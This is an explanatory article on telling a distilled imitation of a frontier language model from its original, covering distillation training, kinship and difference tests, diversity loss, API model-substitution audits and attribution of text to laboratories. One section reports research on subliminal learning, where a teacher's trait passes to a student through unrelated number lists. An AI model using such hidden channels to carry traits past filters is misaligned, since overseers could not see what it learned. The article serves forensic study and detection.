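# Telling a distilled imitation of a frontier model apart from the original by its outputs

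## What is a distilled imitation, and what would have to be proved?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Much of this is routine, because a small student can acquire a good part of a large teacher's ability and costs far less to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, openly distilled its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models. Disputes arise when the teacher belongs to somebody else. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, point out that providers now forbid customers to train competing models on their answers, and that a released model does not by itself reveal whether its developer did so.

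The question became pressing in 2025 and 2026, when owners of closed models reported that rivals were collecting the models' answers in bulk. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. An outsider checking such a charge often has little to examine except the suspect model, the one whose training history is in question.

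### Probabilities, samples and loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the usual definition: a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Inside, the network first gives each possible token a raw score, its logit, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

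probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is the logit and T is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. In a toy example, a sentence can open only with "So" (logit 2), "Therefore" (1) or "Thus" (0). At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, "So" rises to 87% and "Thus" drops below 2%.

The software that runs the model then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield different answers. Someone reading the answer sees only the chosen tokens, not their probabilities.

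Loss measures how well a model predicts a given text. One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in advance, then averages the results. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 give a loss of about 0.92, while a text whose tokens each had probability 0.1 gives 2.30. A low loss means that the model gave the text's tokens high probabilities. The model need not have written the text, so an investigator can compute a suspect model's loss on answers that another model wrote.

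### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. It trained small "student" networks on the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to the possible answers. A classifier shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios contain a lot of information about how the teacher generalises. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single internal setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because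 the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

A developer who distils somebody else's commercial model gets no such numbers. The developer sends prompts, collects the answers and applies supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, write the quantity to minimise as

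average, over prompts x and teacher answers y, of −log q(y | x)

where q is the student's probability and only the tokens of the answer count. This is the student's loss on the teacher's text, up to a division by length.

In the toy example, a student trained on full probabilities receives 67%, 24% and 9% all at once. A student trained on text receives only the word "So", and that single example pushes its probability for "So" towards 100%. Over thousands of answers, the student recovers the proportions, because "So" appears in about two thirds of the comparable places and the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match that frequency. If p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's, the expected loss is H(p) + KL(p‖q). H(p) is the teacher's own unpredictability, which the student cannot change, and KL(p‖q) is the gap between the two models, which reaches zero only when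 they agree. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's whole distribution, including its verbal habits, but the training signal is much noisier than full probabilities and covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer sent. Reinforcement learning, the other common kind of further training, scores answers that the model itself writes and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

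Investigators outside the companies mostly have text too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who requested token probabilities got the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could still get them with reasoning switched off.

Even the text available to a tester is incomplete. Current models write out their step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, but Anthropic's documentation states that customers receive a summary of Claude's reasoning and "never the raw chain of thought". Without the full trace, a test can fail. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined seven publicly released students of R1. It identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when it used R1's full traces, but of none when it used only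 R1's final answers.

### Four questions that people confuse

Research on the origins of AI text and AI models covers several similar-sounding problems, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

*Who wrote this text?* This question concerns a single document. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave strong models one text and asked which laboratory's model had produced it. The best of them named the right laboratory for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. They usually attributed the writing of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. That is wrong about authorship, but it may be a clue to Kimi K3's training, and the researchers mention distillation as a possible reason.

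*Which model is this API serving?* An API lets customers' programs send prompts to a hosted model. Customers pay for a named model but see only the text it returns, so a dishonest provider can answer some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect this by computing the surprisal of each returned token, which is its negative log-probability under the advertised model. Honest providers also alter the text, because they choose their own temperatures, penalise repetition and add instructions that the customer never sees. To allow for this, the method fits one temperature to the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers whose surprisal is still unusual. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest services.

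*Did the developer build this model from another's weights?* Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuning someone else's costs far less than training from scratch. A startup could do that and present the result as its own work. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models random prompts and counts how often their next tokens agree. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test runs the same count against a set of control models and declares a derivation only when the agreement significantly exceeds that of every control. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the derivations it declared were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones.

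To prove distillation, an investigator has to show that the developer trained the model on another model's outputs. The two models need not share weights. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by starting from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, and training it on answers from R1. A correct test of weight ancestry should point to Qwen, and a correct test of distillation should point to R1. An investigator who ran only the ancestry test would miss that R1 was the teacher.

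### The difference test and the kinship test

A difference test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same model. The null hypothesis is that they do, and a discrepancy too large to be explained by chance is evidence against it. A kinship test checks whether a suspect model was trained on a given teacher's outputs. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect was trained independently, and the evidence against it is a closer resemblance to the teacher than independently trained models show.

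The closer an imitation is to its teacher, the harder it is to tell them apart and the easier it is to show that they are related. Suppose a student reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly. Any statistic computed from the outputs would behave identically for both, so a difference test would call them different only as often as it wrongly calls the teacher different from itself. The resemblance would be as strong as a kinship test could register, but it would not establish distillation, because stolen weights or a service that secretly forwarded every request to the teacher would produce the same outputs. A poor copy is easy to tell from the original, but its outputs contain little evidence linking the two.

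The audits in *API-TAIL* give some idea of how much harder a substitute is to detect when it closely resembles the original model. The auditors collected 200 answers under ordinary user settings from a service advertising Qwen3.8-27B, with a tenth of the answers coming from a substitute. They caught practically every case when the substitute was the unrelated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but none when it was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, running on its developer's own platform. When another company hosted that same release, they caught it 69% of the time, so the way a provider runs a model can matter as much as which model it is.

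Real students fall somewhere in the middle. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that a student can perform well while its probabilities remain far from the teacher's, and that the training data and procedure affect the size of this gap. A capable imitation can therefore still differ from the original in ways that a difference test could detect.

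The kinship test is harder because resemblance has several possible causes. Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may behave alike even if neither was derived from the other. Jang and colleagues add that successive releases of one model, or models already linked by distillation, may write so similarly that nobody can identify the exact teacher. Proving distillation therefore requires measuring the resemblance, comparing it with how closely models not distilled from the teacher resemble it, and giving some reason to exclude a common ancestor or a third model that taught both.

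### What an investigator may have to work with

| What the investigator has | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Comparing wording and answers across models | Anyone who can query the suspect |
| Token probabilities | Computing the suspect's loss on another model's answers | Users of open models and of a few commercial APIs |
| Open weights | Running the suspect privately on any text, and training copies for comparison | Anyone, once the developer releases them |
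| An earlier checkpoint | Measuring what changed between two versions of the suspect | Anyone, if the developer released the earlier version as well |
| The teacher owner's logs | Testing on the very prompts and answers that the suspect's developer may have used | The teacher's owner |

Jang and colleagues need only text. Rawat and colleagues need the suspect's token probabilities and a reference checkpoint, a version of the suspect that its developer saved before the suspected distillation. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, assume that the teacher's owner can identify the suspect's queries in its logs. The common label "black-box" obscures some of these differences. Chen and Du reserve it for access to generated text alone, while Rawat and colleagues apply it to their own method, which also uses token probabilities.

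An investigator often has more access to one model than to the other. *Stemma* (2026), a method for tracing one model to another, assumes full probabilities from the source model but only text from the suspect. A teacher's owner has this access, and can measure how probable the suspect's answers are under the teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test and adds independent reference models, because some text is so predictable that any model would assign it a high probability.

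### Error rates

The true positive rate, or power, is the share of real students that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent models that it flags. Precision is the share of accusations that are right, and it depends on both rates and on how many of the suspects were guilty. Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90 to 95%.

Chen and Du show how to attach a false positive rate to a single accusation. They trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning traces and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then measured how closely each predicted the teacher's text. A suspect's p-value is roughly the share of the independent models that match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. The two groups overlapped heavily on single questions but separated completely over 500 questions, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one.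 With 50 independent models, however, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, about 2%, so a stronger claim needs more independent models. The result also assumes that the suspect's developer trained the same way as the researchers.

Most kinship tests choose from a candidate pool, the investigator's list of possible teachers, which may not include the true one. If it doesn't, the test should abstain, reporting that the evidence supports no candidate. Jang and colleagues checked for this by deleting the true teacher from the pool, so that any match would be a false positive. Their test identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics when the teacher was in the pool, and produced no matches when it was deleted. But 19 students is a small sample. A test with a 15% false positive rate would still produce no false positives in about one in twenty such trials. Tests for AI writing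 have been checked on far larger samples. For example, Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 9,687 human documents, and it flagged one.

An abstention doesn't show that a model wasn't distilled, either. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can hide the traces of an earlier teacher from the methods they tried, and they conclude that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

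## What does training on a teacher's answers do to the student's own answers?

A kinship test can detect only what training left in the student. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the student towards all of the teacher's probabilities, including the small ones, so an investigator cannot assume that an imitation will lack the teacher's unusual answers. If they are missing, the cause is how the developer collected the teacher's answers or how much the student could learn from them.

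### How many answers, and to which prompts

Suppose a teacher has a verbal habit that appears in one answer in 10,000. A developer who collects 1,000 answers will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 answers, the chance of missing it falls to about 37%, and 10 million answers should contain it about 1,000 times. Gaps of this kind in the training data shrink as the developer collects more answers.

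A small sample also distorts the rare habits it includes. If the teacher has 500 habits of this kind, 1,000 answers will contain about 48 of them, mostly once each. A habit that appears once in 1,000 answers looks ten times as common as it is. The student therefore learns a few of the teacher's rare habits too strongly and the rest not at all, and a student trained on a different 1,000 answers would learn a different few.

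The volumes in real disputes are much larger. The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 cited billions of tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, one billion tokens is a million answers, and the habit should appear about 100 times. This assumes that the habit can appear in any answer. If the teacher shows it only when drafting contracts, a million answers about programming will not contain it, and the student will draft contracts much as it did before.

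### What temperature does to rare patterns

If the developer samples the teacher's answers at a low temperature, the student learns to favor the likeliest tokens more than the teacher does at its original probabilities, however many answers it trains on. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. If the developer also runs the student at 0.7, the same adjustment applies again and the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

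Sampling the teacher at a temperature below 1 reduces the probability of rare tokens by the largest factor. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, competing with a single dominant alternative, drops to about 1 in 520,000. Ten million samples would then contain it about 19 times instead of 1,000.

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) isolated the effect of the teacher's sampling temperature on its students. They treated a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on its text, and trained 135-million-parameter students on 10 million samples from that teacher. Only the sampling temperature differed between the students. Precision was the average log-probability that the large model assigned to a student's text, and recall was the average log-probability that the student assigned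 to the large model's text. Values nearer zero are better for both. When the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.8, precision rose from −4.52 to −0.79 and recall fell from −4.05 to −4.35, so the students wrote safer text but covered less of what the large model could write. These models were small and trained from scratch, so the sizes of the changes may not carry over to fine-tuning.

Developers have a reason to sample the teacher's answers at a higher temperature, though. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student on 50,000 mathematical answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the student scored 71.9% when trained on answers sampled at temperature 0.6 and 76.1% when trained on answers sampled at 1.0, although its training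 loss stayed higher at 1.0 because the text was less predictable. The best recipe used low-temperature answers first and high-temperature ones afterwards, and reached 81.3%. A developer who trains a student this way leaves fewer gaps for an investigator to find.

### What a small student cannot hold

In the same experiments, Yan and colleagues doubled the high-temperature samples to 100,000. The student's score did not improve on the 2024 contest and rose by 2.8 points on the 2025 one. They concluded that the student's capacity to absorb the variety in the teacher's answers had become the limiting factor.

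Being too small does not by itself make a student favour the teacher's most common answers, however. In a simulation, Cha and Cho drew data from eight separate clusters and fitted a single bell curve to it. The curve settled in the middle, where there was almost no data, because the training loss heavily penalises a model that gives real examples a very low probability. It settled on one dense region and ignored the others only when they trained it on samples from a sharpened teacher, so the pull towards frequent patterns in this case came from the sampling.

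A student's answers can also drift further from the teacher's as they get longer. During supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it continues its own text, so small departures add up. Yan and colleagues had a student answer its training questions again and cut off each answer at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's solution. Many answers hit the limit, and the share that did grew with the length of the teacher's solution. An imitation can therefore diverge from the original even on questions it was trained on.

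### Measured losses of variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the version saved after each stage of training. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A third line went straight from the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) to reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

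The table shows the change in that measure at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Preference training, the middle stage, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (wider sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
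| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training on 2.3 million examples of two teachers' text was accompanied by a steep loss of variety in meaning. With that many examples, too little data is an unlikely explanation. Karouzos and colleagues think that the two related teachers wrote answers from a restricted range and that the model reproduced that range. On creative writing, the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An investigator who counted distinct phrases would have concluded that the model had become more varied.

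Part of the loss of variety comes from the student making fewer mistakes. A base model that gets half its sums wrong produces many different wrong answers, and training removes them. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one coding test, 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

These figures compare a student with its own base model, so they cannot show that it is narrower than its teachers. Other studies do compare students with teachers. *RLKD* (2025) reports that a student trained by supervised fine-tuning followed relatively fixed reasoning paths, while its teacher's were more diverse. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) tested students trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities correct it. These students improved when they had one try at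 a contest problem but fell far behind the teacher when each model had 16. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard version of this method narrows many of the gaps between the two models' probabilities but widens the most severe ones. The two on-policy results are less relevant to copies of closed models, whose owners seldom provide the probabilities that the method needs.

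Image generators show a similar crossover, with one exception. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compared students with their teachers over up to 256 attempts per prompt. Every student was ahead on the first attempt, but with more attempts the teacher overtook it in 16 of 20 comparisons. The exception was LCM-SDXL, a student trained to reach its teacher's result in fewer steps, which kept its coverage and stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. Loss of coverage therefore depends on the training method, and an investigator who finds no loss has not ruled out distillation.

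Research on model collapse had already found such losses. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that rare patterns progressively disappear when models train repeatedly on text generated by earlier models. Distilling once is a single step of that process, and the Olmo measurements suggest it can be partly reversed. The Instruct line started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity, and recovered a median of 40% of that loss when its developers trained it on wider sources.

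### Questions the student has already seen

Distillation can also make a student more confident on the exact questions it was trained on. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80% of S1, a small public collection of questions with reasoning traces, and held out the rest. They had the model answer questions from both parts, always choosing its most probable token. Nearly all the tokens it chose on the training questions had a probability close to 1, while more of those on the held-out questions had low probabilities.

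Token probability deviation measures how far the probability of each of an answer's first 300 tokens falls short of 1, raises each shortfall to the power 0.6 to give small ones more weight, and averages the results. A low score suggests that the model has seen the question. A randomly chosen seen question scores lower than a randomly chosen unseen one about 92% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen questions, the test catches 47% of seen ones.

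Other collections gave weaker results. The same comparison was right 73% of the time on LIMO and 65% on S1.1, where guessing would give 50%. It was also less accurate for smaller students, at 86% on S1 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more. Their training sets held only hundreds of questions, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a student trained on millions.

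Even a perfectly accurate test would not settle a dispute over distillation, because it identifies the questions a model trained on without identifying who wrote the answers. A company could find that a suspected model has unusually high confidence on questions from the company's own logs, but those questions may come from public collections that many developers use. The test also requires the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used on most closed models.

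### Which of the student's sentences come from the teacher?

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for the teacher's influence on new questions. They studied three public students, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They sampled answers to contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, split the answers into sentences, and computed the probability of each sentence under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it.

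A sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher gives it a clearly higher probability than the original student does. Suppose the distilled student gives a sentence an average token probability of 0.85. If the teacher gives it 0.80 and the original student 0.35, the sentence probably came from distillation. If the teacher gives it 0.35 and the original student 0.80, it is left over from before distillation. If both give it about 0.45, the method labels it "boosted", meaning that both models could already write it and training made it more likely. If all three probabilities are nearly equal, the sentence is "shared".

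Teacher sentences and boosted sentences made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences clustered near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its next steps, and they were more common in correct answers. This is good evidence that a student keeps the teacher's behaviour on questions it never trained on, and it suggests that a test limited to a few tokens should use the start of each answer.

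Boosted sentences make it harder to prove that a model was distilled from a particular teacher. They result from distillation, but the teacher assigns them no higher probability than the original student did, so they don't point to the teacher. The labels also depend on already knowing the teacher, since the method identifies which sentences that teacher explains. An outsider would need token probabilities from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The owner of a closed teacher could supply the teacher's probabilities, but would still need access to the suspected model and its earlier version.

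In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues argued that imitation copies a strong model's style more than its ability. Students have since become much stronger. The final model of Yan and colleagues, with 4 billion parameters and 448,000 training examples from gpt-oss-120b, scored 83.3% on the 2025 AIME problems and 68.4% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, and beat some models eight times its size. It is harder to say how much of this ability came from the teacher and how much the student already had. Liu and colleagues note that LIMO-v2, one of their three students, learned from only 800 examples, chosen mainly to activate knowledge the model already had. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) adds that a student can match the teacher's headline score and still lack other capabilities. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the student also acquired the rest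 of the teacher's behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait from text that does not mention it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

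A trait that passes to the student even when a developer filters out every mention of it could be a useful signature of distillation, but Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They explain that if two models start with the same weights and the teacher's are then changed slightly, training the student on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights in a similar direction. If the student started with different weights, training on the same outputs need not give it the teacher's trait.

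Later experiments showed that condition to be a matter of degree rather than a strict rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on filtered numbers and counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student shared a base model from the small Pythia family, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the two models had different initial weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, and the median rise among those was 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another family, OLMo, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points. All these pass rates were well above chance.

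Transfer between model families is also weak or absent in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from 0 of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student given the same data named them in 57 to 80%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for three animals. Preferences seem to pass between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, but prose can also carry a preference through its meaning.

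A student can pick up skills as well as favourite animals from a teacher's unrelated answers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in phrases and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on the text of those answers, improved at letter counting from 27% to 60%. In a harder test, where the skill was predicting the outputs of a random neural network, a student trained on text alone learned only the format of the answers. It learned part of the skill only when it trained on the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at each position.

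When a developer is accused of distilling a closed model, any subliminal traits would usually be faint, because the developer cannot start from the model's unreleased weights and normally receives only text. A faint preference for cats, for example, could have many other origins. Subliminal traits would be more useful in a dispute between two developers who built on the same open model, but an investigator would already expect those two models to resemble each other.

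Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the signal by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Students trained on these lists still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Some of the apparent hidden message is therefore an ordinary difference in frequencies, which anyone with enough samples can count. Earlier work on larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

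### Whose text was it?

Lost diversity is a poor guide to which teacher a model learned from, and it may not even show that the model had a teacher. Preference training lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 23 points, and it doesn't require a teacher's text, since people can also write and rank the answers. Reinforcement learning alone had a smaller effect, leaving 93% of the base model's diversity on average. It could reduce diversity more later in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line, as the reward concentrated the model on one dominant way of solving them. Narrow human data should have a similar effect, because the drop in diversity depends on how predictable the text is, not on who wrote it.

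An investigator also needs a baseline. Karouzos and colleagues could attribute losses of diversity to training stages because every intermediate version was public. With only the finished models, they would have known just that 38% and 34% of the base diversity remained, and an outsider may be unable to measure that baseline.

Those two percentages show the problem with specificity most clearly. The developers of Think used text from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the developers of Instruct added text from OpenAI's models. The two lines lost their variety at different stages but ended up almost equally narrow, so an investigator could not identify either line's teachers from the final figure. To identify the teacher, a test has to look at the particular habits the student kept, such as its sentence constructions or the name it gives itself.

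## Can the original be told from an imitation by reading their answers?

Before asking where a suspect model came from, an investigator can check whether it is simply the original under another name by using a difference test, which statisticians call a two-sample test. The investigator sends the same prompts to both systems and checks whether a single set of probabilities could have produced both sets of answers. Most research on this test concerns checks on API providers, but the calculation is the same when the second system is a suspected imitation.

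### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Because sampling makes even a single model's answers vary, the investigator needs to know whether answers from the two systems differ more than answers from one system differ among themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured this with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a rule that scores how alike two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. For one prompt,

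MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

where k is the kernel, a and a′ are different answers from the original, and b and b′ are different answers from the suspect. The first two terms measure how closely each system's answers resemble one another, and the last measures how closely they resemble the other system's. If the two systems have the same probabilities, the expected result is zero. The investigator averages the result over all prompts.

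Suppose the original answers a prompt with "So it is" and "So it was", and the suspect answers with "Thus it is" and "Thus it was". Each system's two answers match at two positions. The four pairs with one answer from each system match at 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

To judge whether 1 is a large value, the investigator pools the answers, splits them into two groups in every possible way and recalculates the MMD for each split. Four answers can be split into pairs in three ways, and two of these give 1. A value this large would therefore occur two times in three even if the labels made no difference, so these four answers are no evidence that the systems differ, although the systems never opened with the same word. With hundreds of answers there are too many splits to try them all, but a random sample of splits is enough.

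How many answers the test needs depends on the kernel. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect any difference given enough samples, but two long answers are almost never identical, so a small sample will usually contain no matches. A kernel that counts the positions where two answers match can miss some differences however many samples there are, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it detected the most differences with few samples.

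Their main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt from each system and at most 50 tokens per answer. It compared the original with quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money, and with watermarked models, which add a statistical pattern to their text. At a 5% false positive rate, the test's median power against these alternatives was 77.4%. Its power was much lower against the mildest change, rounding the weights to 16 bits.

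Two of their other results are more relevant to distillation. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, and after only 42 training steps the test could distinguish it from the original more than half the time. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. They also compared 13 different models, and the test separated every pair essentially every time, except pairs within the Llama family, which it separated about 75% of the time.

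None of these experiments compared a student with its own teacher. But a distilled model usually starts from different weights than its teacher's and is trained for far more than 42 steps, so a few hundred answers should usually be enough to tell the two apart.

### Honest services that fail the test

The test's sensitivity also makes it flag genuine models. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta released. The MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and Meta's was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those of Meta's weights, which could have several causes.

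*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD test's power against quantized versions of small models was usually close to 5%, no better than its false positive rate. It also reports that the outputs of two copies of the same model could differ widely when different software ran them, even at a reputable provider.

Asking for random numbers gives a sharper test, because language models choose them with strong, characteristic biases. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used these biases to build a detection method called IRIS. For pairs of commercial models whose random answers differed clearly enough, they simulated a provider that sent 30% of requests to the wrong model. IRIS detected this 85% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. But when they compared providers offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute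 this to real differences in quantization and in the low-level code that runs the models. A customer may want to know about such differences, but they don't mean that a provider swapped the model.

Tests are much less able to detect a substitute model when they must allow for legitimate variation in the original's answers. *API-TAIL* generated answers from the advertised model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, which varied the temperature, repetition penalty and hidden instructions, and set each test's threshold high enough to pass all of them. With 200 requests, the MMD test then caught none of the cases in which a tenth of the answers came from a substitute. In a separate check with more answers per prompt, it also missed substitution at rates up to 25%. Gao and colleagues had tested an easier case, in which every answer came from the other model and the test used one fixed reference.

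A rank-based test did no better under the same calibration. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, ranks the service's answer among the local ones, and checks whether these ranks are evenly spread.

The method in *API-TAIL* itself, which fits one temperature to the whole batch and counts the answers that still look unusual, gives each answer a score:

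z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The expected value and the standard deviation come from the advertised model's probabilities at the fitted temperature. An answer counts as unusual if z is above 3, and the auditor flags the service if it gives more unusual answers than honest configurations do.

The study covered 16 combinations of advertised model, request type and substitute, again with 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by the substitute. The method's power was at least 69% in 13 combinations, and the median was 99%. If the list of honest configurations had left out the repetition penalties, the audit would have failed the service run by the model's own developer.

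This method needs the advertised model's weights. Outsiders can use it on open models, but only Anthropic could use it to check a service that claims to offer Claude.

### Naming the laboratory from one text

A sufficiently capable model can attempt the comparison without reference samples. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. Five frontier models then acted as detectors, with no candidate list, tools or examples. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon reached the 98% accuracy already mentioned, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.8%. Naming the exact version was much harder, and Fable 5.2 did so correctly for only one of the 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026.

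Accuracy was much lower for the other eight laboratories, and the detectors often did worse on a laboratory's newer models than on its older ones. The table shows how often they named the right laboratory.

| Model that wrote the texts | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
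| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 89% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 67% | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 15% | 9% | 0% |

The three detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

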